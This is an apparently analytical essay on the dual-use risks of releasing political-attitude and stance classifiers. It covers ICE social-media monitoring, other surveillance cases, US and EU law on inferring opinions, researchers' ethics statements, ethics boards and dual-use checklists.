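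Wright and colleagues designed their identity-fusion classifier for a similar purpose, and it often misclassified writers. In the draft, ICE set no minimum accuracy for judgements about sentiment or violence. It required contractors to explain how they had identified someone, but not how they had decided what that person felt.

Some software probably selects the posts that staff read. YAC News reports that contract data list an average of 15 full-time staff on Amivero's order. If each read one post a minute for eight hours a day, they would read 7,200 posts daily, a tiny fraction of what people publish. ICE's privacy assessment describes searches based on threat-related keywords, which don't require an attitude classifier, but counting negative references would require either a classifier or people to read the results.

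No published account links a visit from agents to a sentiment label. ICE did not need to monitor social media to find David Streever, a New York man, because he had sent its then head a critical email. Joffe-Block (2026) reports in *DHS defends investigating agency critics and giving them warning notices* that agents looked for him at his home, an airport and a hotel about five months later.

The same day agents went to Streever's home, they approached Paigelynne Gonyea at the polling station in Syracuse, New York, where she was working, and gave her a written warning about an Instagram post. DHS says she published an ICE officer's address, which she denies. DHS had offered no evidence when NPR (2026) reported the dispute. It later showed Critchfield a screenshot of a post that appeared to come from Gonyea's account, but had blacked out the part that supposedly contained the address. It is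 still unclear how agents found the post.

### Did ICE use a released research classifier?

The tools named in these documents and news reports are commercial. ICE's *Statement of Need for Shadow Dragon 01 Monitor* (2023) requested a monitoring product by brand name. *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program* (Schwenk, October 2025) reported that ICE had bought software from Zignal Labs, which the Israeli military and the Pentagon also use. An earlier supplier, Giant Oak, looked for "derogatory" posts about the United States to inform immigration decisions, according to The Intercept's *ICE Wants to Know If You’re Posting Negative Things About It Online* (2025).

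None of these sources mentions a classifier that academics released, but a contractor's use of one would be hard to detect. In its 2024 draft, ICE said it would not control how the contractor did the work. It also required the contractor's staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and mark reports "Law Enforcement Sensitive". Subcontractors may be hidden too. Several worked on the monitoring contract that preceded Amivero's without being formally disclosed, according to HigherGov, a contract database that identified them from invoices.

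A company could also build a product on a university's public weights without telling its customers. Many open licences require only that the company keep a copyright notice with the software, which a person named in a dossier never sees. The lack of a known link is therefore weak evidence that ICE's contractors used no academic work. But without a known link, nobody can cite this programme as a proven case of harm from an academic release.

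A simple keyword search can also identify people by opinion, without machine learning. According to *Social Media Monitoring* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, Los Angeles police monitored terms such as "BLM" (Black Lives Matter) and a hashtag insulting Donald Trump. Searching for an insulting hashtag finds a president's critics, but it also finds people who quote the hashtag to complain about it.

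### Other governments and private lists

Police in the Chinese region of Xinjiang have used a data system that combined police, phone and travel records to flag people whose behaviour they considered suspicious. Human Rights Watch obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and reported in 2020 that the system had flagged them. Many had done nothing more than study the Quran, dress religiously or travel abroad. The authorities treated such behaviour as a sign of disloyalty or extremism and sent people to detention camps. Human Rights Watch did not connect the system to a released academic classifier.

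Openly released models have appeared in another Chinese case. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned a group of accounts, probably based in China, that had used ChatGPT to fix code and write sales material for a monitoring tool. The tool was supposed to search Western social media for calls to protest about human rights in China and send reports to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used the tool for this and identified no victims.

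The tool itself appeared to run on a version of Meta's Llama. Of these cases, this one is closest to the harm that critics of open release fear. But Llama is a general model that Meta did not train to detect dissent, so withholding every academic attitude classifier would not have stopped the project. In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning another account, whose user wanted help designing a tool to scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client.

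Private groups can cause serious harm with lists they compile by hand. Canary Mission, an anonymous website, profiles students and academics whom it accuses of hating Israel, Jews or the United States. In a 2025 trial, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security testified that a team had examined more than 5,000 names from the site while looking for foreign protesters to investigate. The site had profiled Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article criticising her university's response to the war in Gaza. Immigration agents arrested her in March 2025 and held her for about six weeks.

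After the American activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in September 2025, campaigners used a website to ask the public to report people who had celebrated the killing. Others posted names and employers on social media. Reuters later counted more than 600 people whom employers or other institutions had dismissed, suspended, investigated or otherwise punished over their comments. The campaigns relied mainly on tips from the public. With an attitude classifier, a much smaller group could have searched for such comments itself, and could do the same on subjects that few people would volunteer tips about.

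### What American law forbids

In the United States, the First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for protected speech, which includes harsh criticism of officials. It does not protect true threats. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that to convict someone of making a true threat, prosecutors must show the speaker at least recklessly ignored the risk that others would see the words as a threat of violence. A negative sentiment label is therefore not evidence of a crime.

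The labelling itself is harder to challenge. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people whose political activities the US Army had monitored argued that the surveillance discouraged free speech. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could not sue merely because the programme existed and made them afraid. They had to show that it had harmed them or was about to. Someone who suspects that ICE has labelled their posts would face the same obstacle.

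Streever has a stronger case because agents came looking for him. The *Streever v. Mullin Complaint* (2026), filed on 6 July, argues that delivering warnings in person can only be meant to frighten ICE's critics into silence. The government has defended such investigations in court. It also says it closed its investigation of Streever at the end of June, before he sued.

In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The judge had heard evidence about Canary Mission's list, but the ruling rested on what officials did to people because of their views, not on how they had found them. In another suit, filed in October 2025, three labour unions are challenging the government's monitoring of visa holders' social media for views it dislikes.

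DHS has also tried to identify critics under a 1930 law about import duties, according to Truthout's *More Details Emerge of Trump's Secret Use of ICE*. EFF has sued for records of how DHS used that power. In one case, an anonymous Instagram user asked a court to block DHS's demands to Meta. DHS fought the request, then withdrew the demands on 16 January 2026, according to *Instagram ICE critic wins fight to stay anonymous as DHS backs down*. The withdrawal protected that user but left no ruling on whether DHS could do the same to other people.

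The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights. The Act has exceptions, including one for records relevant to authorised law enforcement. An agency that describes its monitoring as threat prevention has an obvious argument that this exception applies.

Americans may also find it hard to prove that a list exists. In January 2026 an ICE agent told a woman who was filming that she was now in a database as a "domestic terrorist". Mother Jones (2026) reports that her video of the exchange led to a lawsuit. DHS has repeatedly denied having such a database.

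The First Amendment does not restrict private employers. Some states protect workers' political activity, but no general federal law forbids rejecting a job applicant for their opinions. The United States also has no general data-protection law that would stop a company from using a classifier to infer those opinions.

### What European data-protection law forbids

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people much more protection from companies. It prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and, with safeguards, scientific research.

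The prohibition covers inferences as well as explicit statements. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case from Lithuania in which officials had to publish their partners' names, which could reveal the officials' sexual orientation. The court held that information counts as sensitive if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from it. By the same reasoning, a label that an attitude classifier infers from jokes and hashtags is sensitive data about the writer.

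Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public". A politician who campaigns for a party has plainly made their political views public. A person who shares ten articles about rents has made the articles public, but not necessarily the socialist views that a classifier infers from them. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that a man's public statement that he was gay did not allow Facebook to use other data about his sexual orientation for advertising.

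Austria's postal service used social and demographic data to estimate which parties people might support, and journalists reported in 2019 that it held such estimates for more than two million people. One man, offended that it had linked him to a party he didn't support, sued for €1,000. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that people can claim compensation under these rules for distress without proving that it was serious, but must show that they suffered some harm. Austria's regulator also fined the company €18 million, but a court overturned the fine on procedural grounds.

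The GDPR can apply to researchers who release data. In 2018 EU DisinfoLab, a Belgian organisation that studies disinformation, analysed tweets about a French political scandal and classified over 3,300 Twitter accounts by their politics. Spreadsheets of raw data from more than 55,000 accounts then appeared online. In 2022 Belgium's data-protection authority fined the organisation €2,700 and one of its researchers €1,200. It ruled that people's data is still protected when they post it in public.

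This case involved labels on identifiable people, which count as personal data. The GDPR normally doesn't cover code that contains no personal data. It is less clear whether it covers trained weights. Europe's data-protection authorities said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data. Even if a release is lawful, anyone who downloads the classifier and uses it on named people needs their own legal basis.

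A separate EU law, in force since October 2025, bans using inferred political opinions to target online political advertisements. Police, who follow different data rules from companies, may process sensitive data only where strictly necessary. EU data-protection law does not cover national security.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act bans some biometric categorisation, which sorts people using data on physical or behavioural characteristics such as their faces or voices. Since February 2025, it has been illegal to sell or use a system that infers a person's political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation or certain other traits from such data. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

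The European Commission's guidelines list, as an example of a banned system, one that infers social media users' politics from their photographs to send them political messages. A company that turned Kosinski's face study into such a service would break the law. But a company that inferred the same opinions from users' posts would not break this ban, because the content of a text is not biometric data. This distinction protects people poorly, since posts usually reveal more about politics than faces do.

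The Act classes some uses of text classifiers as high-risk and requires documentation, testing and human oversight for those systems. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses like those below. The table shows how the Act and data-protection law treat six uses.

| Use in the EU | AI Act | Data-protection law |
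|---|---|---|
| A company infers voters' politics from their faces | Banned | Requires explicit consent or another exception |
| Police sort lawfully obtained photographs by inferred politics | May be exempt from the ban, but high-risk | Only if strictly necessary, with safeguards |
| An employer screens applicants' posts for political views | High-risk | Very hard to justify |
| Police profile suspects from their posts | High-risk | Only if strictly necessary, with safeguards |
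| An intelligence service lists government critics | Exempt if solely for national security | Outside EU law; national and human rights law apply |
| Researchers estimate what percentage of people oppose a policy | Usually no special duties | Allowed under research rules, with safeguards |

Free and open-source systems are exempt from most of the Act unless someone puts them on the market or into service for a banned or high-risk use. Systems developed solely for scientific research are also exempt. A university that publishes a stance classifier for measuring opinion will therefore usually have few duties under the Act. If an employer then adapts the classifier to screen job applicants, the employer can take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

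### Regulating use and leaving release free

Some critics of research bans want to punish misuse but leave researchers free to publish. The AI Act largely follows this approach for text classifiers, and most of the cases above support it. Canary Mission needed no classifier, Streever wrote to ICE himself, and ICE bought commercial tools, so a ban on releasing academic classifiers would have protected none of the people affected. Forbidding punishment for opinions covers more cases because it applies however someone learns what a person thinks.

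Rules on use can also treat a pollster and a persecutor differently even if both run the same software, whereas a rule on release applies before anyone knows who will download it. In the United States, a law against publishing a classifier's code would also face a serious constitutional challenge, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

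However, laws on use protect people only if someone discovers the misuse and can take it to an independent court. The detainees in Xinjiang had no such court. Even in the United States, Critchfield says the public knows about ICE's warning letters only because Gonyea kept hers and posted it online. A job applicant rejected because of a classifier's label may never learn that the label existed.

The body that enforces the law may itself misuse the classifier. The Privacy Act, the AI Act and Europe's data rules all have exceptions for law enforcement or national security, which governments often cite as reasons for monitoring critics. Closing these gaps would do more to protect dissidents than keeping classifiers private, because states can buy or build their own. Legislators could require agencies to notify people they have investigated once the case is closed, publish the error rates of their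 tools and let an outside body inspect the lists.

The law is also weak against small groups of anonymous harassers, especially if they live abroad. Such groups often need a finished tool, so good laws on use do not justify publishing a website that labels any named account. These laws do make it easier to defend publishing a paper or the code behind it.

Courts also act after the harm has begun. Öztürk spent about six weeks in detention before a judge ordered her release, and a court ruled the wider policy unconstitutional more than four months later.

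## How authors and reviewers have decided in practice

Few laws restrict the release of an attitude classifier, so researchers mostly decide for themselves what to publish. They often explain the decision in an ethics statement near the end of the paper. In many of these statements, they name serious harms, such as political repression, and then rely on readers not to cause them. University ethics boards and conferences also review research, but the boards mainly protect the people who take part in a study, and conferences mainly use their checklists to ask authors to discuss risks.

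### Five ethics statements

Ameen, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *TruthStance*, collected 523,360 comments from Truth Social, the social network that Donald Trump founded. They had a language model label 107,873 of them as for, against or neutral towards the post or comment each replied to. They published the comments, the labels and information about the commenters for anyone to download.

In *StanceNakba Shared Task*, Aldous, Biswas and colleagues (2026) ran a competition on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In one part, teams built classifiers that label the author of a single English post as generally pro-Palestine, pro-Israel or neutral.

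Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, trained a language model on American political news to detect ideology and stance in many kinds of text. They tested it on speeches, news articles, and the combined posts of individual Twitter and YouTube users.

The table compares these three projects with Allaway and colleagues' stance classifier for tweets and Oded's study of Reddit comments on the Israel-Gaza war.

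| Project | What others can get | Misuse named | Reason given for the work or its release | Safeguard that is more than a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameen and colleagues | Comments, labels, information about writers, code | Political profiling, targeted harassment, punishing people for their posts | Researchers had no public collection of full Truth Social conversations | A licence, which they describe in two conflicting ways |
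| Aldous and colleagues | Labelled posts, on request | Surveillance, political profiling, targeted persuasion, repression | Researchers have neglected conflicts and Arabic | Usernames removed; a request form |
| Liu and colleagues | Model and code; new datasets on request | Giving people a political label they do not want | The public and researchers need tools for measuring ideology | Twitter and YouTube test data not passed on |
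| Allaway and colleagues | Trained models | Targeted advertising and disinformation; employers checking staff | Rough knowledge of public opinion is better than none | None on the models |
| Oded | Code, prompts, labels for some public comments | Targeting or harassing people during a war | Cheap measurement of opinion from data already public | No profiles of individual users |

Ameen and colleagues described specific harms but did little to prevent them. They limited access to authorised researchers while preparing the dataset, which protected it only until they published it. They asked other researchers to avoid drawing conclusions about individuals from the data, but one of their analyses tracks how users' stances change over five comments in a conversation. Although they reported only the overall pattern, anyone who downloads the data could repeat the analysis and keep each user's results.

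Their licence is also unclear because they call it "NonCommercial" but abbreviate it as "CC BY", which allows commercial use. A political consultancy could cite the abbreviation as permission. Neither licence would stop a government from profiling people, whereas Becker and colleagues' licence for DimStance at least prohibits government use.

Aldous and colleagues went further by removing usernames and profile information and requiring people who want the data to fill in a form and agree not to identify anyone or use the data for surveillance. The form is a safeguard only if somebody turns applicants down, and the paper gives no criteria for doing so. They also plan to share post numbers instead of text where the platform's rules require it. This protects people who delete their posts, because the numbers then retrieve nothing, but anyone with the number of a post that is still online can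 use it to find the author.

They also write in their statement that, to reduce bias, trained annotators followed standard definitions and settled disagreements. That was true only of the Arabic posts, because the English labels came from a search engine. If a search for "I stand with Israel" found a post, the researchers labelled it pro-Israel and deleted the phrase. A person who quoted the phrase to mock it could therefore have received the wrong label.

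Allaway and colleagues relied on rules that others would have to enforce. They pointed out that their training data did not identify users, so they could not target anyone themselves, and that using the tool to target people would break Twitter's developer terms. But leaving identities out of the training data does not protect people whose posts a stranger later feeds into the model. Twitter's terms also would not bind an employer who pasted in posts from another website.

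They also wrote that nobody would deploy the technology until it was more accurate, although they had already put the models online. They argued for release by comparing a tool that makes mistakes with having no information about public opinion, or only what someone could learn from reading a few examples. This is a reasonable case for building the tool, but it does not show why strangers needed the trained models as well as the paper.

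Liu and colleagues suggested that anyone using their model should warn readers about its errors and let people opt out of being measured. A newspaper that rated politicians could do both. But someone who secretly labels job applicants will not offer an opt-out, and the researchers cannot provide one once the model is on another person's computer.

Oded's statement most clearly links a decision to leave something out to a possible misuse. Oded did not build or report profiles of users because others could use them to target people during the war, so nobody can simply download a list of Reddit users who support one side. The protection is still limited, because the code and prompts are public. The study also reports how many comments the average active user wrote, so the data must contain a way to tell accounts apart, and somebody with the same data could group the labels by account.

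Oded is also not entirely clear about how many labels are public. One part of the paper describes releasing a corpus of 2.7 million labelled comments, but the ethics statement describes releasing labels for a subset. Readers would need to know which is right to judge the risk.

### What researchers say they do

Two small surveys of researchers have covered misuse, but only the first, by Kaffee and colleagues, covered what researchers do to prevent it. Between April and June 2022, they surveyed people who study or build language technology, advertising on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Only 48 of the 256 participants completed the survey, and most of the others answered little beyond the opening questions about themselves.

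Of those who finished the survey, 77 per cent thought dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. When asked how they limited misuse, the most common answer, given by 31.8 per cent, was that they took no steps. Another 22.7 per cent said they chose tasks they thought were hard to misuse, but did not explain how they could tell. Others wrote ethics statements or restricted access to their work.

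Respondents mostly considered misuse while developing an idea or writing the paper, and less often after submitting it, when other people could start using their work. Most had access to an ethics board, but only 37.5 per cent felt positive about their institution's support in preventing misuse.

The survey is weak evidence about the whole profession. Even with a random sample of 48 people, the margin of error on the 31.8 per cent would be about 13 percentage points. This sample was not random, since people who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the true share who take no steps could be higher. A few respondents, however, opposed the whole idea, including one who wrote, "Please don't ruin science." Only three of the 48 worked in Asia and one in Africa, and the survey closed before ChatGPT appeared.

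van Miltenburg's survey of researchers who work on text-writing software had a similar problem. The executive board of the Association for Computational Linguistics had asked each of its special interest groups about the possible harms of its work. In October 2024 van Miltenburg sent questions to one group's mailing list, which had between 400 and 500 members, and 23 replied. That is a response rate of about 5 per cent.

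Some replies show why researchers find it hard to agree on a policy. One respondent called the question about negative effects "ridiculous", comparing the technology to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink. Others wanted authors to explain the risks of their work or submit their plans to an ethics board. But one suggestion for reducing harm was to publish as much as possible so that others could examine the work.

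These results provide little evidence about deliberate misuse, because van Miltenburg defined dual use more broadly than Kaffee and colleagues did. Van Miltenburg's respondents could count any unintended harm, and they mentioned job losses and energy use as well as scams. Neither survey compared respondents' answers with what they had released.

### What ethics boards protect

University ethics boards grew out of efforts to protect patients in medical research. They check that participants have consented and that the study does not expose them to unreasonable risks. For the hypothetical classifier that detects opposition to a dam, a board might ask whether the people hired to label 3,000 posts had consented and could skip abusive ones. It would be less likely to ask what could happen to a villager the finished classifier labelled an opponent.

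In the United States, this gap is partly deliberate. Federal rules count someone as a human subject if researchers interact with them or obtain identifiable private information about them. Analysing public posts usually involves neither. Under the rules, boards should also not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. This keeps boards from blocking research over political implications they dislike, but it also means they have no duty to consider people who are labelled after the study ends.

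In *Anti-Establishment Sentiment on TikTok*, Xu, Hasell and Tomkins (2025) trained classifiers to detect posts that accuse institutions of working against ordinary people. An ethics board approved the survey in which they paid people to label videos. The labellers gave consent, received warnings about explicit content and could decline to review any video. These protections are sensible, but they don't cover TikTok users, whose videos a stranger might classify with the code that Xu and colleagues published.

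Oded did not seek approval from an ethics board, on the common grounds that the study used public data and involved no contact with participants. But the danger Oded describes, that someone could use the labels to harass people during a war, exists whether or not a researcher contacted them.

Liu and colleagues also use the language of participant protection when they conclude that their model and dataset pose "no greater than minimal risk". Under US research rules, a study has minimal risk if it is no more likely to harm participants than everyday life is. Collecting the news articles they used to train the model may meet that standard, but it is much harder to say the same of a general-purpose tool for inferring people's politics, because the risk depends on who uses it and on whom.

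Stanford University has tried a broader review, the Ethics and Society Review, which considers how a project could affect society, including through dual use. Researchers must complete it before they can receive money from a university AI funding programme. The review's team reported that it covered 41 proposals in its first year, and that 58 per cent of the researchers they surveyed said it had influenced the design of their project. This is encouraging, but the figure relies on the researchers' own accounts and does not measure whether the review led anyone to withhold a tool.

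### What conference checklists ask

Conferences in machine learning and language technology require authors to fill in a checklist when they submit a paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics' checklist includes a question about whether authors discussed the risks of their work, and the guidance gives surveillance as an example. Kaffee and colleagues therefore overstated the problem when they wrote in 2023 that existing checklists did not yet cover dual use. But authors only have to discuss the risk, and a paragraph like Ameen and colleagues' is enough.

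NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, also asks authors whether they have described safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer "yes", "no" or, if they judge that their paper poses no such risk, "not applicable". A team releasing a classifier for sentiment or hate speech could choose "not applicable" because similar tools already exist, without considering whether theirs covers a new language or is easier to use.

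Reviewers can challenge the answer, but they have limited time and little information. They would need to know who might want the tool, what those people could already do, and whether a smaller release would serve the same research purpose. None of the five statements in the table covers all three points. By the time reviewers read a paper, its authors may already have put the code online.

### A checklist for dual use

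Kaffee and colleagues used their survey to write eight questions that conferences could add to existing checklists. Five are about what others could do with the researchers' work, and three are about what the researchers and their institution have done to prevent misuse. The table applies the questions to the dam classifier's weights and to a summary showing only the percentage of people in each region who oppose the dam.

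| Question | Classifier weights | Regional percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Have the researchers stated the intended use? | Yes | Yes |
| Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | Yes | Possibly, to choose regions to watch |
| Could it have a military use? | Possibly | Possibly |
| Could someone use it to harm or oppress a group? | Yes | Possibly, by punishing a whole region |
| Could someone use it to manipulate people? | Yes, by choosing whom to target | Possibly, by choosing where to campaign |
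| Did the researchers use available resources to limit misuse? | Depends on the team | Depends on the team |
| Did their institution train them about misuse? | Depends on the institution | Depends on the institution |
| Did an ethics board review it for dual use and approve it? | Depends on the institution | Depends on the institution |

The questions would prompt a team to consider surveillance, which Liu and colleagues did not mention. But they cover only whether misuse is possible, and almost anything that measures opinion could help someone do harm. A cautious team might therefore give much the same answers for the regional percentages as for the weights, even though only the weights can be used to label a named person. The questions also do not cover how likely the misuse is, how much a release would add to it, or whether the researchers could release less.

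Someone who answers "yes" to the questions about misuse does not have to change anything. The last two questions could also disadvantage researchers who have no ethics board or training, even if they plan a release carefully.

Kaffee and colleagues did not test whether their checklist changes what researchers publish, and they describe it as a way to start a discussion. They cite evidence from medicine that simple checklists reduce human error, but the medical evidence is mixed. A 2009 study in eight hospitals found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when staff began using a safety checklist. A later study of 101 Ontario hospitals found no significant fall in deaths after they adopted one.

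Checklists are also easier to use in surgery, where they remind staff to do things everyone agrees they should do, such as confirming which operation the patient needs. Researchers who fill in a dual-use checklist may recognise the danger and still disagree about whether to publish. Kaffee and colleagues acknowledge another criticism, that checklists can shift responsibility away from the people who create the software. A team could treat a completed form as proof that it had dealt with the problem.

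The Stanford review is the best evidence here that questions from outsiders can influence a project. But the Stanford panel could hold up a team's funding, so a form with no consequences might not work as well.

### Who should decide

Researchers know the most about what their classifier can do, but they also gain from publishing it. University ethics boards are more independent, but many people who build classifiers have no access to one. Some of van Miltenburg's respondents raised this problem for people in industry, and it also applies to hobbyists. If conferences required ethics board approval, they would have to provide another route for such authors.

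Professional associations could set up that route, but it is unclear who would do the work. Van Miltenburg, who chaired the group that ran the 2024 survey, doubted that its small board should be responsible for dual use as well as the finances, website and mailing list. One alternative was a separate working group. Several respondents thought Van Miltenburg's group should work with others or let the Association for Computational Linguistics take the lead. Leins and colleagues had already questioned whether the association had the authority or resources to act as a gatekeeper.

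None of these bodies necessarily includes the people whom a classifier would label. Researchers can consult those people without giving them a veto, as Wang and Kosinski did when they showed their results to LGBTQ groups before submitting their paper. Consultation is harder when a tool works on any subject, because its makers cannot know who will be at risk. If a classifier only labels attitudes to one dam or one war, its makers can at least find organisations that represent people on each side.

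The timing of a review matters as well as who carries it out. Kaffee and colleagues suggest that researchers could discuss dual use when they register a study plan in advance, but note that harms are often clearer once the tool exists. A university reviewing a proposal can still persuade a team to collect less personal data, but nobody yet knows how accurate the classifier will be. The best time to decide what to release is after the team has tested the classifier and before it puts anything online.

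Such a review would delay publication and need paid staff. Stillwell and Kosinski found that vetting requests for a single dataset became too much for two people. A panel could keep the work manageable by focusing on releases that label identifiable people or can be run on any named account, and exempting teams that publish only group figures.
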